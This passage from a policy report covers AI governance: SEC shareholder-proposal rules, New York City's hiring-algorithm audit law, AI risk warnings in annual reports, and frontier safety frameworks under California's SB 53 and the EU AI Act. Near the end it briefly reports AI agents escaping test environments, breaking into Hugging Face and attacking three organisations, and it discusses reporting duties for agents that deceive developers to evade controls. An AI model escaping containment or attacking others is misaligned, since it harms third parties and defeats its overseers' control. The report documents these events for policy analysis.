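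Some filers did worse than the overall rate suggests. Four of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Mondaq's *Shareholder Rights Group report recaps 2026 shareholder proposal season* says that companies also excluded proposals on new subjects that had no clear precedent. That could be a particular problem for AI, where new questions arise every year.

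On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its main argument is that Congress never gave it the authority to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that many of the original reasons for the rule have not held up and that a federal rule has discouraged states from writing their own. Atkins denies that the SEC wants to silence shareholders. In his *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026), he argues that states will compete to design sensible rules.

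*Lobby Day*, by the shareholder campaigner James McRitchie (2026), reports the SEC's estimate that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits, and he cites the close-vote study as evidence that proposals can be worth far more than they cost. He is right that the SEC should have tried to count the benefits. But the close-vote study concerns governance proposals that pass, so it is weak evidence of the value of AI proposals, which have failed. Evidence of benefits also would not answer the SEC's argument that it lacks the legal authority for the rule.

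Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that other opponents fear a "race to the bottom", in which states attract companies by making proposals harder to file. Texas already lets some companies require a filer to own as much as $1 million of shares. Shareholders could still raise a proposal at the meeting where state law allows it, but they might have to pay to send out their own voting forms. A second proposed SEC change would let managers vote the shares of anyone who returned the company's form without ticking a box to stop them.

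The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC could make a final decision before the 2027 meetings. If the rule were rescinded, large investors would still get private meetings, because managers want their votes in director elections. A small investor can now bargain privately with managers by offering to withdraw an AI proposal, but could not do so without the right to put it on the ballot.

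## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Shareholders can ask a company to report on its AI, but a disclosure rule can require it to. New York City's Local Law 144 is one such rule, and it aims to protect job applicants. When the city began enforcing it in July 2023, the law became the first in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Few employers have published an audit, and the city has seldom checked whether employers comply.

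### What an employer has to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or a promotion. It applies to early screening as well as to final decisions, but not to software that looks for people to invite to apply. The job must be tied to an office in the city. An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023):

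- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race every year;
- publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

A violation costs between $500 and $1,500 a day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500. The law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. Applicants cannot sue under it.

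The employer does not have to act on the results. It may keep using a tool that rejects most candidates from one group if it publishes the figures, though other discrimination laws still apply. Illinois went further in January 2026, when its human rights law began to specifically prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

The New York law applies only if the tool also "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet that test: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each must comply. An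 employer that uses the same tool but gives its score 30% and a recruiter's rating 40% does not have to have the tool audited or notify applicants, unless it uses the score to overrule the recruiter.

### The impact ratio

The audit is based on one calculation, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances to the next stage.

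Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 135 of 300 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9 for women. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal test, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Auditors must also calculate the ratio for each combination of sex and race, which can reveal bias that doesn't show up in the separate ratios for sex and race. If four groups were equal in size and a tool advanced 50% of white men and Black women but only 30% of Black men and white women, the ratios for sex alone and for race alone would all be 1. The ratios for Black men and white women would each be 0.6. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16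 months. None had a ratio below 0.8 for sex alone, but 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8 for race or for a combination of sex and race.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the calculation leaves them out. Suppose that in the example above, another 100 people applied without giving their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced only 135 of 400 women, and their ratio was 0.675. If it advanced them all, the ratio was 1.175. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of audits. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it puts all the missing people in one group. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

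When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median, which is often the wrong cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

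### What a good ratio leaves out

The law does not require anyone to test a hiring tool's validity, meaning whether it identifies people who can do the job. A reporter who tested one interview app answered only in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. An app that was equally wrong about everyone would still have excellent impact ratios, as would one that picked applicants by lottery.

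The required audit also omits disability, age and pregnancy, all common grounds for discrimination. A video interview tool that gave lower scores to people with a speech impairment could pass the audit every year.

Auditors are also allowed to leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is sensible for very small groups, since a rate based on five people means little. But because the cut-off is a percentage, an auditor with data on 10,000 applicants could omit a group of 190, which is enough people for a useful estimate. In practice, the groups left out are mostly Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

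Finally, the ratio covers only the tool. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether they would do better or worse with human recruiters, because nobody has to publish the recruiters' ratio.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues assigned them 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of companies, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

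The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. Students who did not find an audit report clicked through 19 pages on average.

The students found no audit for 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law did not apply to the one it used. It might never have heard of the law, or still be waiting for an auditor. It might also have had an audit and withheld it, or posted it somewhere the students did not look. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers are allowed to send notices by email and the students did not apply for any jobs. Some of these explanations are breaches and some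 are not, but an outsider can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 completed a survey, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors' accounts were less reassuring. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and some thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had posted a report with low ratios for two groups and taken it down before the students began.

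So employers probably do hold back some of the worst results, but not all of them, because just over half of the audits in the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues contained at least one low ratio. (The two figures are less far apart than they seem. An audit may contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the second count.)

### What the rules left to auditors

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing, largely because it left the industry to define the most important terms. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt.

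The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The city's guidance bars people from auditing a tool if they work for the employer or the software's vendor, helped to make or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. These rules address some conflicts of interest but not competence, since the city requires no qualification and has no list of approved auditors.

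Auditors also had trouble getting the access they needed from employers and vendors. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and controls the software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors have an interest in complaining, since they would gain from a law that required deeper audits, but the published audits support their complaints.

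An employer using a tool for the first time may rely entirely on results from other companies, even ones that hire for different jobs and set different pass marks. When too little real data exists, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About one in six audit reports used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that in some of these, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to come out roughly equal for every large group, even if the tool itself favors some groups over others.

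### How the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches, DLA Piper reports. These concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers posted the results. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had therefore published something. If the department missed most of the problems in audits it reviewed,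 it was unlikely to find employers that had published nothing.

The agency enforcing the law relied on complaints to find violations, but hardly any reached it. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as job applicants with a complaint about hiring software. Operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. One caller was advised to complain to the employer they were complaining about.

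The department replied that it had limited resources, which is fair, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The latter claim carries little weight, because the department seldom looks for violations and its helpline misdirects most callers, so it would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask some of them to demonstrate their tools. It would not commit to finding out why so few people complain or to looking for offenders without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all 17 potential breaches, so the number of actual breaches among them is unknown.

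Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The Comptroller seems right, since the department had reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

The department has changed since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but in August 2026 the department's page on the law, *Automated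 Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered only guidance and recordings from 2023. Another round of test calls would be an inexpensive way to check whether the complaints system now works.

### Where the law loses its force

Adoption is weak because employers decide for themselves whether they must comply, and they have reason to decide that they don't. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while an employer that doesn't publish it is unlikely to be fined. Employers can also lawfully avoid the requirement by giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

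Enforcement then depends on applicants noticing breaches that may be hidden from them. The department asks anyone who complains to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who was unlawfully given no notice may not know that software was used, let alone which software. With few complaints coming in, a regulator that waits for them has few cases to investigate.

Two changes would help with both problems. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and having the city publish all audits in one place. With both changes, a missing audit would prove a breach, but only if the city could show that the employer used the tool, perhaps by asking vendors for their customer lists.

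There is little evidence that the law has changed decisions. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. The law affected that employer, but this may not have helped applicants, who may now face recruiters whose biases nobody measures.

### An audit market and a first set of data

The law's defenders can say that it was a first attempt, and that it created a market for algorithm audits and a public body of audit results. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations in that market. The results cover tools from 22 vendors, and researchers have turned them into an open dataset. Other governments can now see which parts of an audit rule fail. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it may do most of its good inside companies, by making employers measure what their software does and ask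 whether they need it.

This defence is correct but incomplete. A legislator drafting an audit law today can know to specify the data, the register and the regulator's duty to review the audits. But six researchers, not the city, assembled the dataset. They spent hundreds of hours finding the audits, and employers had overwritten some of them with the next year's version. As long as no regulator reads the audits closely, careful auditors also have little protection from rivals who charge less.

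Neither of the two studies of published audits measured whether the law changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues argued that the public record made this impossible, because nobody knows which employers use the tools and the employers that publish audits are not typical. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how these tools affect employees, which may offer the best chance of an answer. To show whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, that research would also have to cover applicants the software rejected and use hiring records from before July 2023 for comparison.

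## AI risk in companies' annual reports

A company listed on a US stock exchange must describe its main risks in its annual report, the 10-K. It cannot decide that the requirement does not cover it, as employers in New York could to avoid publishing a bias audit. Many companies now mention AI in their 10-Ks, but few give details that an outsider could check.

### Why the warnings are broad

An SEC rule called Item 105 requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. Companies must disclose a risk of harm to other people only if it could cost the company enough to matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that a misleading AI-generated image in Google's search results may be too minor, relative to Alphabet's revenue,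 to need disclosing.

Companies can face SEC penalties and shareholder lawsuits for false statements or half-truths in these reports. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that one had.

Lawyers warn about nearly everything in annual reports. A 1995 law protects companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the forecasts came with "meaningful" warnings. A longer list of warnings is more likely to include whatever eventually goes wrong. Precise statements can go out of date or help someone who is suing, and hardly anyone sues a company for warning too much. Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, but lets them do so at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors".

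Broad warnings can make risk disclosures less informative. Companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose these risks regardless of their exposure, and the link between disclosure and later breaches weakened, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

### More mentions, few details

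In the largest count of AI warnings, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 of the companies. Most were about the law or competition, such as the cost of complying with new rules or the fear of falling behind rivals. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or people losing their jobs to AI. Large technology companies tended to blame possible harms on other people's misuse of their products. The researchers found vague, standard wording in every group of companies, but did not measure how common it was.

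A British study did. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The model also rated how specific the passages were:

- **Boilerplate** could appear in any company's report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".
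- **Moderate** passages name an area of risk but do not explain how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it.
- **Substantive** passages explain both, with named systems, concrete controls or measurable targets.

Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, only 67 were mainly substantive, or about 10% of those reports and 4.3% of all reports. About as few were pure boilerplate. Nearly 80% were moderate, usually naming a risk without going into detail. Jaworski and Sutton call the ratings approximate because separating moderate from substantive reports takes judgement. But the substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, while the share of reports mentioning AI risk has quadrupled, so companies do not seem to become more specific with practice.

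US companies are also writing more about AI, but a smaller share of what they write describes AI they actually use. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined 26,279 passages about AI in the filings of large US companies in the S&P 500. About 26% of the passages from 2017 to 2022 described AI the company was using, compared with 13% of those from 2023 to 2025. Descriptions of actual use per filing more than tripled, but other discussion of AI grew faster. Some of that other discussion may be useful, since Karasan's category of actual use would also exclude a serious warning about a future risk.

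*When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk and Financial Management*, offers slight support for the idea that companies that write a lot about AI may have learned to control it. The study followed 53 large US companies from 2020 to 2024 and counted AI terms in their 10-Ks, along with references to weak financial controls, corrected accounts and official investigations. References to these problems rose with a company's AI mentions up to about 123 mentions a year, and fell as AI mentions increased beyond that.

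Only 7.5% of the observations were beyond the turning point, which gives limited support to the interpretation that companies struggle while they adopt AI and later improve their controls. The study also used raw word counts, so a company that wrote a longer report could have scored higher on both measures. It did not examine whether the warnings about AI were specific or whether AI had caused any of the problems.

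### Warnings compared with incidents

A better test of the warnings is whether they cover what later goes wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases. In 1,901 of them, a listed company had made or used the system and had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked the models against human coders.

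In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed or someone attacked it, but in 2% of cases of harm to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and independent Turkish news sites lost most of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Alphabet had warned investors about the first type of harm but not the second.

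This is to be expected from a rule about risks to investors, and the omissions do not show that anyone broke it. The share of incidents in which companies had failed to disclose the relevant type of risk also fell, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, the test was generous, because a general sentence about a company's AI could count as disclosure. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. The comparison excludes OpenAI because its shares are not listed, although the databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

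The SEC's focus on investors cannot be the only reason for the gaps, because they also appear in documents where companies are free to discuss other harms. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports, AI policies and similar documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk in any of these documents. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it does.

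### Does the board oversee AI? Eight per cent or forty

Two counts of board oversight of AI appear to contradict each other. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) that 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed such oversight. The AI Company Data Initiative, a Thomson Reuters Foundation project, put the figure at 40% of almost 3,000 companies worldwide, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*.

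Company size probably explains some of the difference. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* found that 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025, against 6% of the Russell 3000, which includes many small companies. If the worldwide sample contained more large companies, its average would be higher. Size cannot easily explain the whole gap, though, because even the S&P 500 figure is little more than half the worldwide figure of 40%.

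The two projects also defined oversight differently. ISS counted oversight by the board, while the initiative counted oversight at "board or committee" level. A bank with an AI steering committee made up only of managers, such as its chief technology officer and chief lawyer, could meet the initiative's definition but not ISS's. Differences between countries in law and reporting habits may account for the rest of the gap.

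Both figures can therefore be right, but neither measures how often directors discuss AI or what they decide. The initiative's other results suggest that much of the oversight is limited. Only 2.7% of the companies reported a formal register of their AI models, so many of the boards and committees in the 40% may be overseeing systems that their companies have not listed.

### Penalties for claiming too much

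The SEC has mostly used its powers against people who exaggerate their AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, although it had not built that capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The firms paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively.

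Later cases involved larger claims:

- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, then recently delisted from Nasdaq, had misled investors about its software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the software removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on most orders. The company was in financial trouble and paid no fine.
- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by passing off the work of human contractors as AI.
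- In autumn 2026 the SEC sued two shell companies over a fake AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people, as Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports.

More cases may follow. The SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors (EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026)). SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. But the SEC's enforcement actions overall fell from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 348 in the 2026 fiscal year, WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports.

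These cases probably discourage companies from claiming to have AI products that don't exist, although a fine of $225,000 would not deter a large company. They give companies little reason to disclose the dangers of AI that works, because none of them punished anyone for omitting such a danger. They may even encourage vagueness, since a lawyer who has read about Delphia could reasonably advise a client to warn about AI in general terms and avoid specific claims about it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, and they suggest that fear of AI-washing charges may be part of the reason.

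### What happened in the mines

The strongest evidence that disclosure in financial reports can make people safer comes from US mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Congress added a section to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act that required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator had already been publishing those records on its website for ten years, so the law revealed almost nothing new, but it put the records where investors would see them.

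Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by listed companies with other US mines, to which the rule did not apply. An earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), compared how safety records changed after the law at about 2,700 mines owned by listed companies and about 23,500 others. Relative to the other mines, the listed companies' mines had 11% fewer citations for safety violations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer serious injuries per hour worked.

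The rule applied to companies because they were listed, regardless of how careful they were, which makes this a natural experiment. Listed companies might still have reacted more strongly to public anger about the explosion. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine, and found that listed and unlisted companies had responded alike. The two groups had also followed similar trends before 2010. Inspectors do not seem to have recorded listed companies' serious violations as minor ones, because citations for minor violations also fell.

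The improvement also reduced coal output per hour worked at the listed companies' mines by about 7%. The researchers calculate that this added labour costs equal to 0.9% of revenue.

Investors are the likeliest reason for the change. A company must tell them within four business days if an inspector issues an "imminent danger order". Share prices fell by an average of 0.4% in the two days after such a notice, and by 2% after a company's first. Mutual funds also sold shares, reducing their holdings by more than twice as much as when an order had appeared only on the regulator's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

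The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The average fall in share prices was barely distinguishable from chance, and three-quarters of the companies never filed such a notice. Managers may also have acted out of embarrassment, since they now had to sign off on their safety records every quarter.

Another disclosure rule had a comparable effect. A study cited by Saeri and colleagues found that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

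### What AI lacks

Applying the mine rule to AI would be difficult because there is no official record of AI incidents for companies to copy into their financial reports. Mine operators must report injuries to the regulator and can go to prison for hiding them. AI incident databases depend largely on journalists, who miss many incidents and focus mostly on large, English-speaking companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

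AI also has no equivalent of the government inspectors who visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write citations under common rules. Without such inspectors, a company that published a count of its AI failures in its annual report would be assessing itself, and, as with internal audit, a higher count might only mean that the company searched more carefully.

Comparable figures would be even harder to produce. Injuries per hour worked mean much the same in any mine, but 40 chatbot incidents could be a poor record for a company with 10,000 users and a good one for a company with a billion. Regulators would have to choose a different unit for each use of AI, such as wrong decisions per 1,000 loan applications.

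Cars come closest to meeting these conditions. In 2021 the US road safety regulator began requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and it publishes the reports by company. It does not publish the miles driven, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates from the reports alone. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. Crash reporting may have contributed to Tesla's higher figure, but Tesla also faced lawsuits and its risks were easier to foresee.

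The mine rule has no materiality test, so a company must report a serious citation even if no investor would care. Legislators could easily copy this feature in a rule for defined AI incidents, without waiting for better statistics. Such a rule would still mostly cover common, limited harms rather than rare disasters.

### Two versions of one warning

Saeri and colleagues recommend asking every company about a standard set of AI risks, plus those that matter most in its industry and role, and asking what it is doing about each. A useful answer would also include how widely the company uses the system, its measured failure rates for this year and last, and the point at which the company would stop using it.

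Imagine an insurer that uses a purchased model to make the first decision on home insurance claims. Its annual report might contain this:

> We use artificial intelligence in parts of our business. AI is a new and evolving technology that may produce inaccurate or biased results, which could harm our reputation and financial condition.

Or it might contain this:

> In 2026 a model we buy from a supplier made the first decision on 212,000 home insurance claims and rejected 31,000. Our staff rechecked 2,000 of the rejections, chosen at random, and found 90 wrong (4.5%), up from 3.1% in 2025. This suggests we wrongly rejected about 1,400 claims. Most of the errors followed an update in March that the supplier made without telling us. We have reopened every rejection made since then, set aside $6 million to pay valid claims, and now require ten days' notice of updates. If the error rate passes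 5% in any quarter, the head of claims must return all first decisions to staff.

An investor could use the second version to estimate the cost, and a customer whose claim the insurer rejected in April would have good reason to complain. The insurer's lawyers would therefore object to publishing it, especially if rival insurers published only the first version. A rule requiring every insurer to recheck a random sample and publish the error rate would answer part of that objection, because rivals would have to explain their figures too.

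## Published safety frameworks and how outsiders score them

California and the European Union (EU) now require frontier developers to explain how they handle the dangers their AI poses to the public. The main document is the safety framework, which Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing voluntarily in 2023. Researchers have started to grade these frameworks, and regulators can now fine companies that neglect the underlying legal duties.

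### What the two laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable ones can comply. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

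| | SB 53 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company publishes it, reviews it every year and explains any major change within 30 days | The company sends it to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Risk reports | A public report with each new model, and regular summaries to the state of the risks from internal use | A detailed report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market |
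| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Responsibility for risk | The framework describes how the company makes sure that staff follow it | The company assigns four tasks: overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and checking that the controls work |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous reporting channel | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder to staff of the policy |
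| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. Because a developer must implement its framework, one that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law. But SB 53 sets few minimum standards for the commitments in a framework and, unlike the Illinois law, requires no audit.

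In California, the public can read most of a framework, while the European Commission's AI Office receives the details in the EU and the public may see very little. The European arrangement is better for sensitive material, but it makes frameworks harder for outsiders to score. Fines can also be much larger in the EU, where a developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

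SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow, mainly covering those that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If an AI agent escapes from a test and steals data without hurting anyone, the developer has to report it only when the agent deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face met that definition.

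### The first attempts at enforcement

That break-in and a similar disclosure by Anthropic have led to the first test of the EU's powers. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October 2026 the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

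The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. The Commission can point out that both companies promised to assess risks throughout development when they signed the code, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which the summer's worst incidents happened.

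In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with that level of cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), so the group could not ask a court to settle the question. Because companies can be fined under SB 53 for breaking their own rules, they have an obvious reason to keep those rules ambiguous.

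### Sixty-five criteria

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies made the same promise but had not kept it.

The 65 criteria come from work by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risks, and governance. A company receives one of seven marks for each criterion, including 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, 90% for an excellent one and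 100% for the highest possible standard. The other two marks are 10% and 75%. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

One criterion is whether a company describes the most harm it will accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. No company scored above 10% on a related criterion that also requires a probability, such as a limit of one chance in a thousand per year.

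Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so most companies promise far less than their competitors have shown is possible.

The gap is widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best answers would score 75%. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model. Far fewer described anyone who could challenge that decision:

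- Only Anthropic clearly had an executive in charge of risk, and it scored 75%.
- Only G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee of managers, which earned it 90%.
- Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft had the highest mark, 50%.
- All 12 scored 0% for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, a criterion in the group on reducing risks.

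### What a mark of 90% means

Stelling and colleagues report that three companies have a board committee that oversees risk: OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver, which score 90% each, and Anthropic, which scores 25%. But they also write that Anthropic had no designated risk committee, so two is the better count.

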